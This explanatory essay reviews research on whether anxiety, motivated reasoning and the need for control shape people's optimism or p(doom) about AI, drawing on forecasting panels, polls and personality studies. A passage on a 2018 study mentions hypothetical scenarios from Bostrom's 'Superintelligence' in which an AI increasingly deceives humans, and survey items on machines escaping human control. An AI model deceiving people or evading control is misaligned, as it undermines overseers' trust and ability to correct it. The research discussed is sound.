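# Do temperament and psychological needs predict AI optimism and doom?

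## What does it mean to say that temperament drives a belief about AI?

Expectations about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) range from great benefit to human extinction, and both specialists and laypeople disagree. AI optimism is the expectation that advanced AI will on balance benefit humanity. Pessimists often express their view as p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Each side tends to explain the other's view by psychology. Optimists say pessimists are anxious or have a religious longing for the end of the world. Pessimists reply that optimists cannot face bad news or have salaries that depend on ignoring it.

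Temperament means a person's stable emotional tendencies, such as proneness to worry. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions often and strongly, comes closest to what people mean by a gloomy temperament. Psychological needs are separate from temperament, and even a calm person can have them. They include the need for a sense of control, meaning or belonging, which a belief can satisfy whether or not it is true.

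The disagreement that temperament might explain is large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives detailed recent estimates from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Members of the public answer the same questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked all of them how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

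The answers depended on how fast the forecasters had to assume AI would improve. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and those figures rose to 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert also put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, including AI, at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid, so these experts attribute most of the risk in that scenario to AI.

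A median doesn't show how much individuals differ. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. LEAP's figures are more than two years newer, but they do not update that survey, because they concern a different event. A war or plague that killed a tenth of humanity would count for LEAP but fall far short of extinction, while humanity could lose control of its future to machines without any mass death. Estimates of p(doom) in general are hard to compare for the same reason. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or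 the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

### Attitude, worry and probability

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The magazine The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June, said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The polls were about four months apart and covered slightly different populations, but the gap is probably mostly due to Quinnipiac asking how concerned people were and The Argument asking how likely they thought extinction was. A person can reasonably worry a good deal about a 2% risk of extinction.

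The reverse also happens. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Alternatively, many of these voters may never have considered the question before the pollster asked, and their "likely" may have expressed a mood more than an estimate.

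A general attitude to AI is different again. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said harm and 34% said good. Someone can answer that question thinking about job applications and fake videos, without considering extinction. Reports often mix these measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) says in adjacent sentences that pessimism about AI outweighs optimism and that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

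LEAP offers a good test of whether attitude can stand in for probability, because its organisers asked the same three groups about both within a few weeks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. The public was the least favourable group, but it also gave the lowest probability of harm. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median probability given to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. These are group figures, and the probability of such an event is not p(doom),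 so they do not settle how the two answers are related within one person, but they do make it unsafe to infer a probability from an attitude.

A person can also have great hopes for AI and serious fears about it, so AI optimism and p(doom) are not two ends of one scale. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about benefits, again under slow and rapid progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected Americans to have a life expectancy of 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. Rapid progress is also the condition under which the median expert saw a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

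Questionnaires measure neuroticism partly by asking people how much they worry, so finding that people with high scores also report more worry about AI nearly restates the score. Finding that they assign higher probabilities to catastrophe would be more interesting, but their greater worry is only weak evidence of that.

### What counts as motivated reasoning

The usual accusation is that the other side believes what it wants to believe, which is a stronger claim than that temperament and belief are linked. The standard account of how this could work comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

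Wanting to be accurate tends to make people more careful. In a simulated murder trial described in Kunda's review, the psychologist Philip Tetlock led some participants to expect that they would have to justify their judgments to others. The order of the evidence swayed them less than it swayed the other participants, but only if they were told about the task before they saw the evidence rather than after. Wanting to be accurate doesn't always help, though. In a later experiment, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information they had.

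Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for both cases. The term's narrower, more familiar meaning is searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. On Kunda's account, the wish guides a search through memory, so that supporting facts and rules of thumb come to mind more readily than conflicting ones. The person may combine the supporting material into a new theory. If the result looks good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer, the person accepts it, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. If they can't build such a case, they give up the conclusion, which is why Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

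If Kunda is right about the mechanism, that limit is unusually loose for predictions about AI. A student who wants to expect good marks has to take past marks into account, but someone forecasting extinction has no past cases and must rely on theory and judgment. Respectable arguments exist for a probability of 1% and for one of 50%, so a forecaster's wishes could shift the estimate in either direction.

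People can have a motive to believe that doom is likely, because an unpleasant belief can still be useful to the person who holds it. Psychologists have described several such uses. Compensatory control is the theory that people who feel they lack control put more faith in an outside source of order, such as God, government or progress. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with their group's, whether the group is pessimistic or optimistic. A person may also have a professional stake in a claim, meaning income, status or a career that they would gain or lose if it were accepted.

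The oldest objection to explanations of this sort is still serious. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that researchers could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. Some theorists decided that the experiments then in use could never settle the dispute. Kunda responded by looking for the mental steps by which a wish would have to influence a belief, and considered the evidence for such effects considerable. But a study that merely finds optimists and pessimists disagreeing in the expected direction does not answer the critics, because it does not show that motives caused the disagreement.

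### Four routes from a person to a belief

If people with one temperament have a higher p(doom) than people with another, at least four processes could have produced the difference.

The most obvious one is motive. An engineer might own shares in an AI company that would lose most of their value if governments decided the technology was dangerous. The engineer easily remembers past technological scares that came to nothing, and looks for the flaw in each new paper on AI risk. A researcher at an AI safety charity, whose grants would end if the danger proved small, looks for the flaw in each reassuring paper. Both are engaged in the motivated reasoning that Kunda described.

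Temperament can also produce the same disagreement by shaping people's starting assumptions, even when they aren't believing what they wish were true. LEAP's forecasters, for instance, differed over whether smaller AI disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. There is little historical evidence to settle it, so forecasters have to rely on their general sense of how well people cope with trouble, and an anxious person may be more pessimistic about that than a calm one.

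Such starting points can still affect people's conclusions after a great deal of honest reasoning. Suppose an anxious reader begins with a 20% probability of catastrophe and a placid one with 2%, and both judge a new piece of evidence to be four times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each reader's starting odds by four. The anxious reader's odds go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%, while the placid reader ends at about 7.5%. Both treated the evidence identically, and the anxious reader would have preferred a lower answer.

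A selection effect is a pattern produced by who enters a group or answers a survey, not by what the group does to its members. For example, on 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the talk. Before it, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already 40 to 60%, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had answered 5% to much the same question.

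Part of that gap probably comes from the wording, since respondents to the Harvard questionnaire had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Part may also come from the progress AI made in the more than two years between the surveys. But the audience at a free evening lecture with that title is not representative of Massachusetts. The researchers aren't a neutral baseline either because, as Kestin and Soares point out, people who choose a career in AI may never have been much troubled by its dangers.

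The same evening also shows how differences in exposure to information can affect people's estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to people's estimates when they arrived, so the difference between the groups appeared within about an hour. Kestin and Soares interpret this as belief updating. They may be right, but one of them was also the speaker, newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree, and the study had no comparison talk by an optimist. Kestin did raise counterarguments in the conversation after the talk. Whatever the quality of the case they heard, the newcomers could change their minds without wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

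Of the four routes, only the one through motive is motivated reasoning, but temperament can play a part in all of them. An anxious person may find comfort in a community that takes the fear seriously, may start from darker assumptions, may be more likely to attend a lecture on extinction, and may read more about threats in general. The correlation between neuroticism and p(doom) in a one-time survey combines these effects. It also includes any influence in the other direction, since living for years with a p(doom) of 50% could make a calm person anxious.

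In the strict sense, temperament drives a belief about AI if the same person, with the same information but a different temperament, would have reached a different estimate. In a looser sense, it also drives the belief of someone whose anxiety led them to read more, and whose reading changed their estimate. The distinction matters because debunking arguments depend on a belief's cause having no connection with its truth, and reading more about a danger may well have such a connection.

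### How much is a correlation of 0.15?

Studies of personality and opinion usually report their results as a correlation (*r*), which ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means there is no linear relation between two measures, and 1 means they rise together along an exact straight line. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in one measure, or how much people differ on it, that the other statistically accounts for. For example, if neuroticism correlated with pessimism about AI at *r* = 0.15, it would account for about 2% of the variance in pessimism (0.15² = 0.0225).

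Few people have a feeling for 2% of a variance. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed something easier to picture. Draw two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher score on the trait also has the higher score on the other measure. If both measures follow the bell-shaped normal distribution jointly, the probability is

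1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the angle in radians. The same formula gives the chance that a person above the median on the trait is also above the median in pessimism. For *r* = 0.15 it comes to about 55%. Knowing that someone is more anxious than most people would thus let one guess which half of the pessimism scale they fall in 55 times out of 100, where tossing a coin would be right 50 times. For comparison, in Karl Pearson's data of 1896 the heights of fathers and sons correlated at 0.40, which corresponds to 63%.

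Kauk calculates that researchers' estimates in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.15, a person one standard deviation above average on the trait would give an estimate about 3.5 points higher on average. By comparison, the median estimate among LEAP's experts rose 8 points, from 2% to 10%, when they were told to assume rapid instead of slow progress. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about different events and because p(doom) estimates are far from normally distributed, with many near zero and a long tail of higher ones.

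Small correlations matter more at the extremes. Under the same assumptions, someone two standard deviations above average on the trait, a level about one person in 44 reaches, would have nearly a 9% chance of being among the most pessimistic 5% of the population. Measurement error also makes a real correlation look smaller. If random error makes up 30% of the variance in both the personality score and the pessimism score, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies an underlying one of about 0.21, and the share of variance in pessimism that the trait accounts for rises from 2% to between 4% and 5%.

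The remaining 95% or more includes everything the study left out, such as group loyalty, money, what people happen to have read, and how they understood the word "catastrophe", so it doesn't measure how far people follow arguments.

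## Do anxious people expect worse outcomes from AI?

Anxious people tend to view AI slightly more negatively than calm people. It is harder to tell whether they also expect worse outcomes from it, because researchers have mostly asked people how they feel about AI, not what they think will happen.

In June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults, and later published the results as *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025). They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly split them into two groups. One group talked to ChatGPT or one of two companion apps, Replika or Anima, for at least ten minutes before filling in a questionnaire. The other group filled it in without talking to a chatbot first. The questions covered AI as well as personality,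 self-esteem, social skills, loneliness and comfort with technology.

Guingrich and Graziano define p(doom) as the probability that AI will take over the world. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, quotes two of the p(doom) statements, "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most participants disagreed with these statements, which both measure worry rather than estimated probability.

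People who scored higher for neuroticism or loneliness had a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. People who were agreeable, comfortable with technology or high in "social health" (Guingrich and Graziano's term for sociability, social competence and self-esteem) had a more favourable view. The abstract gives the direction of these correlations but not their size. In a sample of 402, a correlation of about 0.10 is enough for statistical significance, so any of them could be small. The personality test had only two questions for each trait, so random error probably weakened the correlations. However, one of the two neuroticism questions is about being anxious and easily upset, which overlaps with statements that begin "I worry" and may have strengthened the correlation for neuroticism.

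The random assignment tested whether talking to a chatbot changes attitudes. It doesn't help with the question of anxiety, since researchers can't assign people a temperament. OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism* reports that the conversation left overall attitudes unchanged, though it is a vendor's summary and so a weak source for a scientific result. The conversation also lasted only ten minutes, and the 2023 chatbot was far less capable than current ones. The summary reports average agreement with the p(doom) statements of 3.40 on a seven-point scale, a little below the neutral 4.

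That low level of worry is probably out of date, judging by the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, although Quinnipiac asked a different question of a different kind of sample. Even if average worry has changed, the same kinds of people may still worry more than others, and several other teams have measured those differences.

### Neuroticism in four more samples

*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) tested a prediction, publicly registered before data collection, that more neurotic people would view AI more negatively. The answers of 298 Americans, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, did not support this. The correlation between neuroticism and a favourable attitude was −0.07, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The personality test had eight questions on neuroticism and gave consistent results, so crude measurement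 does not explain the finding. But with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.18 and 0.04, so the result does not contradict the larger studies that did find a link.

*Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* lists the attitude scale's statements. A third of them are about feelings, including "I am afraid of AI" and "I have strong negative emotions about AI". If overlapping questions about emotion were enough to produce a correlation with neuroticism, this scale should have shown a clear one, but the result was weak.

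Two other traits predicted attitudes better in the same sample. Agreeableness correlated with a favourable attitude to AI at 0.22, and conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect secret plots behind events, correlated at −0.22. Perhaps disliking AI has more to do with distrust of the people who run it than with nervousness. The Big Five together explained a further 8% of the variance in attitudes after accounting for age and gender.

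Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation*, used Polish data from December 2023 and found that more neurotic people had slightly less positive attitudes toward AI (a correlation of −0.11). The attitude scale had four statements, on whether AI will improve the respondent's life and work, whether the respondent will use it, and whether it is good for humanity, which is close to AI optimism. In Talik's regression, someone with the highest possible neuroticism score would score about 4 points lower on attitude than someone with the lowest, on a scale from 4 to 40. Talik removed 102 of the 1,024 respondents as statistical outliers, leaving 922. That may have weakened the correlation, since a small link between temperament and attitude shows most at the extremes.

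The largest sample comes from *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025), which translated the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) into Japanese and gave it to a Japanese sample of 3,689 people in March 2025. The GAAIS is a widely used questionnaire with separate scores for positive and negative attitudes. Neuroticism correlated at −0.17 with the positive score and at 0.14 with the negative one. With a sample this large, either correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the second correlation means that more neurotic people have more negative attitudes toward AI depends on how the questionnaire is scored.

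### A "negative" score that means a milder view

The original GAAIS has twelve positive statements and eight negative ones, such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous". As *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* explains, researchers score the negative statements in reverse, so strong agreement that AI is dangerous gets one point and strong disagreement gets five. A high score on either half of the scale is therefore favourable to AI, even on the half labelled "negative attitudes".

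Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, surveyed 253 students at three Chinese universities between July and October 2025. The label "negative attitudes" can easily mislead readers of the abstract, because the Chinese version of the scale uses the same backward scoring, in which higher scores mean less negative attitudes. Neuroticism correlated at −0.26 with these scores, so the more neurotic students judged AI's shortcomings more harshly. The abstract also links openness and agreeableness to higher scores, so the open and agreeable students were more forgiving.

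Neuroticism had almost no relation to the positive half of the scale among these students (−0.04). More neurotic students were about as interested in what AI could do for them, but less tolerant of its faults (−0.26). That second correlation looks large beside the others, but in a sample this small the true value could plausibly be as weak as −0.14. However, Qi and colleagues excluded anyone with current mental health difficulties or in psychological treatment, which probably removed some of the most anxious students and weakened the correlation.

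The Japanese scoring is harder to work out. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat a high score on their negative subscale as a more hostile attitude to AI, and most of their results fit that reading, since people with less education and people who seldom used AI scored higher. But the subscale also correlated at −0.37 with a separate measure of distrust in AI, which would mean that the people most hostile to AI distrusted it least. If a high score instead means a milder view, as in the original scale, the distrust result makes sense, but the neuroticism result changes sign and anxious people come out as slightly more forgiving of AI. The distrust questionnaire may equally have a scoring problem. Neuroticism's correlation of −0.17 with positive attitudes is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on how either measure is scored.

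A minus sign in the table always means that more neurotic people take a less favourable view. For the Japanese negative subscale, the table follows the original paper's interpretation.

| Study | Data collected | Sample | Neuroticism and a favourable view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Before February 2024 | 298 US adults | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Talik | December 2023 | 922 Polish adults | −0.11 |
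| Yamaguchi and colleagues | March 2025 | 3,689 Japanese adults | −0.17 on positive statements, −0.14 on negative ones |
| Qi and colleagues | July to October 2025 | 253 Chinese medical students | −0.04 on positive statements, −0.26 on negative ones |

The consistent direction matters somewhat because most other traits lack it. Conscientious people were more positive about AI in Japan (0.30) but less positive among the Chinese students (−0.21). Agreeable people viewed AI more favourably in the American, Japanese and Chinese samples, but agreeableness had no relation to views of AI in Poland. Openness was the only other trait whose correlation had the same sign in all four samples. More open people viewed AI more favourably, though only slightly in Poland (0.06).

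### Anxiety or a dim view of life in general

In Guingrich and Graziano's survey, people with high self-esteem, easy social relations, little loneliness and few negative emotions tended to view AI more favourably. These are, broadly, people whose lives are going well. They may like AI somewhat more because they like most things somewhat more, rather than because they are unusually calm about threats.

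Talik tried to test an idea of this sort using positive orientation, a general tendency to see the good side of oneself, one's life and one's future. The questionnaire for it combines self-esteem, life satisfaction and optimism. Positive orientation correlated at 0.15 with a favourable attitude to AI and at −0.43 with neuroticism. When Talik entered both traits into the same regression, the effect of neuroticism fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Talik concludes that positive orientation fully accounts for (completely mediates) the link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI.

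The data support only a more modest conclusion, that a general outlook on life predicts attitudes to AI at least as well as anxiety does. Half of the original effect remained, and a sample of 922 may be too small to detect an effect of that size. A mediator should also come between cause and effect, but Talik measured everything at the same time. Neuroticism might worsen people's general outlook and, through it, their view of AI, or a run of bad years might worsen all three. The two questionnaires also overlap, since both touch on how good people feel about themselves.

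People might also describe both themselves and AI favourably because they want to make a good impression. Stein and colleagues checked for this in an earlier sample of 490 Americans, using a questionnaire that detects people who claim implausibly good behaviour. Scores on the questionnaire had almost no relation to attitudes to AI (0.04), so this is unlikely to be the reason.

Loneliness is harder to interpret. Lonely people tend to score higher on neuroticism, so loneliness could correlate with attitudes to AI even if only neuroticism affects them. Loneliness might also have its own effect. A lonely person could dislike chatbots as one more substitute for human company, or welcome them for the same reason. The American data fit the more negative reaction better but don't show why it occurs.

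There is less evidence on clinical anxiety. The developers of one 2025 questionnaire, which scores positive and negative attitudes to AI separately, found that both were at most weakly related to psychological distress. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), a psychiatric review, treats catastrophic fear about AI's future as a distinct form of distress. It suggests that people who tolerate uncertainty badly, or who habitually expect uncertain events to end in disaster, may be more prone to it. These traits could plausibly affect people's forecasts about AI, because its future is so uncertain. But the review also lists public debate and warnings from prominent experts as things that can strengthen such fears, and calm people can hear those too. Fear of AI may also cause a person's anxiety.

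In studies, "AI anxiety" usually refers to worries about AI rather than an anxious temperament. *Born to Fear the Machine?* (2025) describes anxiety toward AI agents as concern about lost jobs, invaded privacy, misinformation and machines that escape human control. A calm person who has read a lot about computer security could score high on several of these. If people with high AI anxiety are also pessimistic about AI, it is largely because the two measures cover the same concerns.

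Excessive optimism is hard to measure for the same reason. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes a trait of viewing AI's benefits too favorably by neglecting its dangers. Among 543 people from several countries, scores for this trait overlapped strongly with answers to single questions about liking or disliking AI. People who felt in control of their own lives tended to score higher. To show that someone neglects the dangers, researchers would need to know what that person has considered and how large the dangers are. An attitude questionnaire can't measure either, so a well-informed optimist might get the same score as a careless one.

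### From liking AI to expecting harm

In 2018, psychologists came closer to measuring expectations in a study of the Dark Triad, the antisocial traits of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and narcissism. They gave 325 people scenarios from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI's capacity to deceive humans grows with its intelligence. Participants rated how plausible the scenarios were and estimated their probability.

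Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how much risk people saw in the narrow AI systems of the time, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five. For the scenarios about much more capable AI, the researchers reported a link with the Dark Triad among participants who said they knew something about machine learning. When people judge whether a machine would deceive them, they may draw on their ideas about deception in general, which differ between manipulative and trusting people. But a subgroup result is more likely than most to be a fluke, and expecting an AI to deceive someone is different from expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

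Stein and colleagues measured the same three traits, but adding them to age, gender and the Big Five explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance in people's general attitude toward AI. So a trait may predict how risky people think AI is while barely predicting whether they like it. Neuroticism might show the reverse pattern, with a small link to liking AI but none to the probabilities people would give for its outcomes.

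Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, measured 159 Americans' attitudes to AI, their fear of the technological singularity, and the bad consequences they expected from AI. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. People with a more favourable attitude to AI expected fewer bad consequences, but the correlation was only −0.35, so attitude accounted for about 12% of the variance in expectations. Fear of the singularity predicted expectations better, with a correlation of 0.51, or about 26% of the variance. Even with a correlation of that size, many people could be afraid without expecting much harm, or expect harm without being especially afraid. The list of bad consequences also included increased loneliness, so expecting bad consequences does not necessarily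 mean expecting extinction.

Coelho and colleagues did not measure neuroticism, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it might affect expectations. If the two halves of a scale are weighted equally where a study has both, the four correlations in the table average about 0.12, or about 1.5% of the variance in attitudes. Weak predictors are common in this field. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. tested twelve, including age, gender, income, politics and religion, on 403 American adults in October 2025. Together they accounted for 8% of the variance in concern about AI.

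If neuroticism affects what people expect only by making them like AI less, its correlation with expected harm is about 0.12 × 0.35, or 0.04. Among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, estimates of p(doom) had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If other people's estimates vary as much, a person one standard deviation more neurotic than average would give an estimate about one percentage point higher.

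Anxiety could also act more directly, through fear. If neuroticism correlated with fear of AI at 0.26, as it did with harsh judgments among the Chinese students, the same calculation would give 0.26 × 0.51, or about 0.13, and a difference of three points. Both figures come from treating a questionnaire about bad consequences as a measure of p(doom), so they indicate only the rough scale of the effect, but they are small compared with the differences among the researchers.

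## Does the need for control shape what people expect?

Neuroticism explains little of what people think about AI, but even a calm person can dislike having no control over events, and hardly anyone can personally influence how AI develops. According to the theory of compensatory control, people who lack control look for order outside themselves.

Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, describe how the need for control is supposed to shape belief. When something such as a serious illness makes people feel that they have little control over their lives, they also think that events are random, which they find uncomfortable. They may try to regain control by acting, even if only by performing a superstitious ritual. If they can do nothing, they believe more strongly that someone or something else is in charge, such as God or the government,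 and the discomfort eases.

In a classic 2008 study, the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues asked some participants to describe a pleasant recent event they had no control over, and others to describe one they had controlled completely. Those who recalled a lack of control then believed more strongly in a God who controls events. The task made no difference when the questions presented God as a creator, which suggests that people wanted someone to be in control, not just religious comfort.

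The theory could explain optimism about AI. People who can't steer the technology may find it reassuring to believe that progress tends to work out, or that a superhuman AI will run the world better than politicians do. But the theory could explain belief in doom just as well. People with many vague worries about AI may find one definite danger easier to live with, especially if it comes with a plan, such as a treaty to stop the companies responsible. *Step by step*, a review of research on science as a source of order, argues that people can make up for a lack of control just by seeing the world as orderly, even if they don't think anyone is running it. A detailed account of how AI will kill everyone isn't comforting, but it is orderly in this sense.

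Researchers have credited threats to control with a wide variety of effects. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* lists stronger belief in God, intelligent design and conspiracies, as well as superstition, stereotyping and defence of the existing system. Two of these, defending the system and suspecting a conspiracy, are nearly opposite reactions.

If low control can lead to either optimism or doom, finding that powerless people are optimistic barely supports the theory, because the opposite finding would have fitted too. Its supporters would have to say in advance who will react in which way. They might predict, for example, that a loss of control makes people who trust technology companies more optimistic and people who distrust them more pessimistic. Or, if uncertainty is what distresses people, they might predict that those who feel powerless will move away from a p(doom) of 50%,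 the most uncertain estimate, toward 0% or 100%, even if the group's average stays the same.

### Belief in progress and in science

*Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four studies that tested whether low control strengthens belief in progress, which Rutjens and two colleagues first published in 2010. Most participants were women in their early twenties. In the first study, 36 people recalled either an event they had controlled or one they had not, and then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who recalled a lack of control rated the essay's author lower, at an average of 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.6 in the other group.

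People in a bad frame of mind might dislike any critical essay, so the second study, with 155 people, added an essay criticising the Dutch railways. Participants who had just given three reasons why the future is uncontrollable again judged the critic of progress more harshly than the others did (4.1 against 5.0), but judged the critic of the railways about the same (4.6 against 4.7).

The other two studies come closer to AI optimism because they asked people what would happen to the world, rather than asking them to rate a writer. One compared 25 students on a plane with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and agreed more with hopeful statements, for example that the world will be better in two decades (4.1 versus 3.4 on a seven-point scale). But the researchers did not assign students to fly, and students on their way to a holiday may be more hopeful anyway.

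In the last study, 43 people drew lines on graphs to show how they expected the world to change. Those who had first recalled lacking control and given reasons why the future is uncontrollable drew steeper lines. By 2100, their lines for technology rose by an average of 17.8 mm, compared with 14.1 mm in the other group, and their lines for morals and society rose by 6.8 mm, compared with 1.1 mm. They were evidently not just repeating ideas from the task, since calling the future uncontrollable doesn't suggest that it will be better.

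These effects are large, but most of the samples were small. The difference in the first study was nearly one standard deviation. Only large differences reach statistical significance in groups of that size, so the effects published from small studies tend to be larger than the true effects.

Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific faith*, measured belief in science with statements such as "The scientific method is the only reliable path to knowledge". They questioned 52 rowers less than an hour before a race and 48 others at a training session. The rowers about to race felt more stress and agreed more with the statements (4.0 against 3.5 on a six-point scale), but again the groups were not randomly assigned. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60 staff and students at two British universities to write about either their own death or dental pain. Those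 who wrote about death scored higher on belief in science (3.9 against 3.4). That difference was statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.024), but the joint test of both beliefs the researchers measured was not quite significant (*p* = 0.069).

Farias and colleagues point out that someone can have confidence in science and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. Anyone who expects a superhuman machine, whether they welcome it or fear it, needs a good deal of confidence in what science can build. Belief in technological progress also may not respond to thoughts of death. In *A March to a Better World?* (2016), reminders of death affected belief in social and moral progress, depending on how religious people were, but not belief in scientific and technological progress.

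In surveys, however, people who believed more strongly in scientific and technological progress were more satisfied with their lives, partly because they felt more in control of them. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer (2016) report this in *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction*, which uses a representative Dutch sample (nearly 1,500 people, according to the magazine Reason) and data from 72 countries. Belief in progress was linked to satisfaction in 69 of the 72 countries, while religiosity was linked to it in only 23, according to the University of Cologne's *Believing in scientific progress makes people more satisfied than believing in God*.

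In Rutjens's study of students on planes and on campus, by contrast, the stronger believers in progress felt less in control (a correlation of −0.36). Both results fit the theory if losing control makes people turn to a belief in progress, which then restores their feeling of control. That may be true, but then a correlation in either direction would fit the theory. A simpler explanation for the survey results is that people whose lives are going well probably feel in control, feel satisfied and expect things to keep improving. They would be much like the people with a positive general outlook in Talik's Polish sample, who also tended to like AI.

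If faith in progress does reassure people, it may also make them less careful. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which people acted in less environmentally friendly ways after the researchers portrayed science as advancing fast enough to bring society's problems under control. Such reassurance could make AI optimists pay less attention to safety without changing how likely they think a disaster is.

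### The original experiment, repeated

Kay's 2008 experiment on belief in God had nine people per group. Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay himself, calculated that an experiment that small had at most a 17% chance of detecting the effect if it was as large as later research suggested. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then repeated the experiment with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States.

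The effect did not appear. On a seven-point scale, Americans' belief in a controlling God averaged 3.37 after they recalled a lack of control and 3.20 after they recalled having it. The Dutch averages were 2.55 and 2.76, the opposite of the predicted direction. Using Bayes factors, Hoogeveen and colleagues found that the American data were about 11 times more probable if the task had no effect than if it had the predicted one, and the Dutch data about five times more probable.

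One defence of the theory is that the task in the failed replication never threatened anybody's control. Participants who were asked to recall an uncontrollable event said they'd had little control over it, but they felt no less in control of their lives in general. This is understandable given what they remembered. One American, for example, described a dinner at which a neighbour quietly paid the bill. By contrast, Rutjens asked for unpleasant memories, and in the graph-drawing study the people who had recalled a lack of control did feel less in charge of their lives. So the failed replication doesn't directly refute the experiments on progress.

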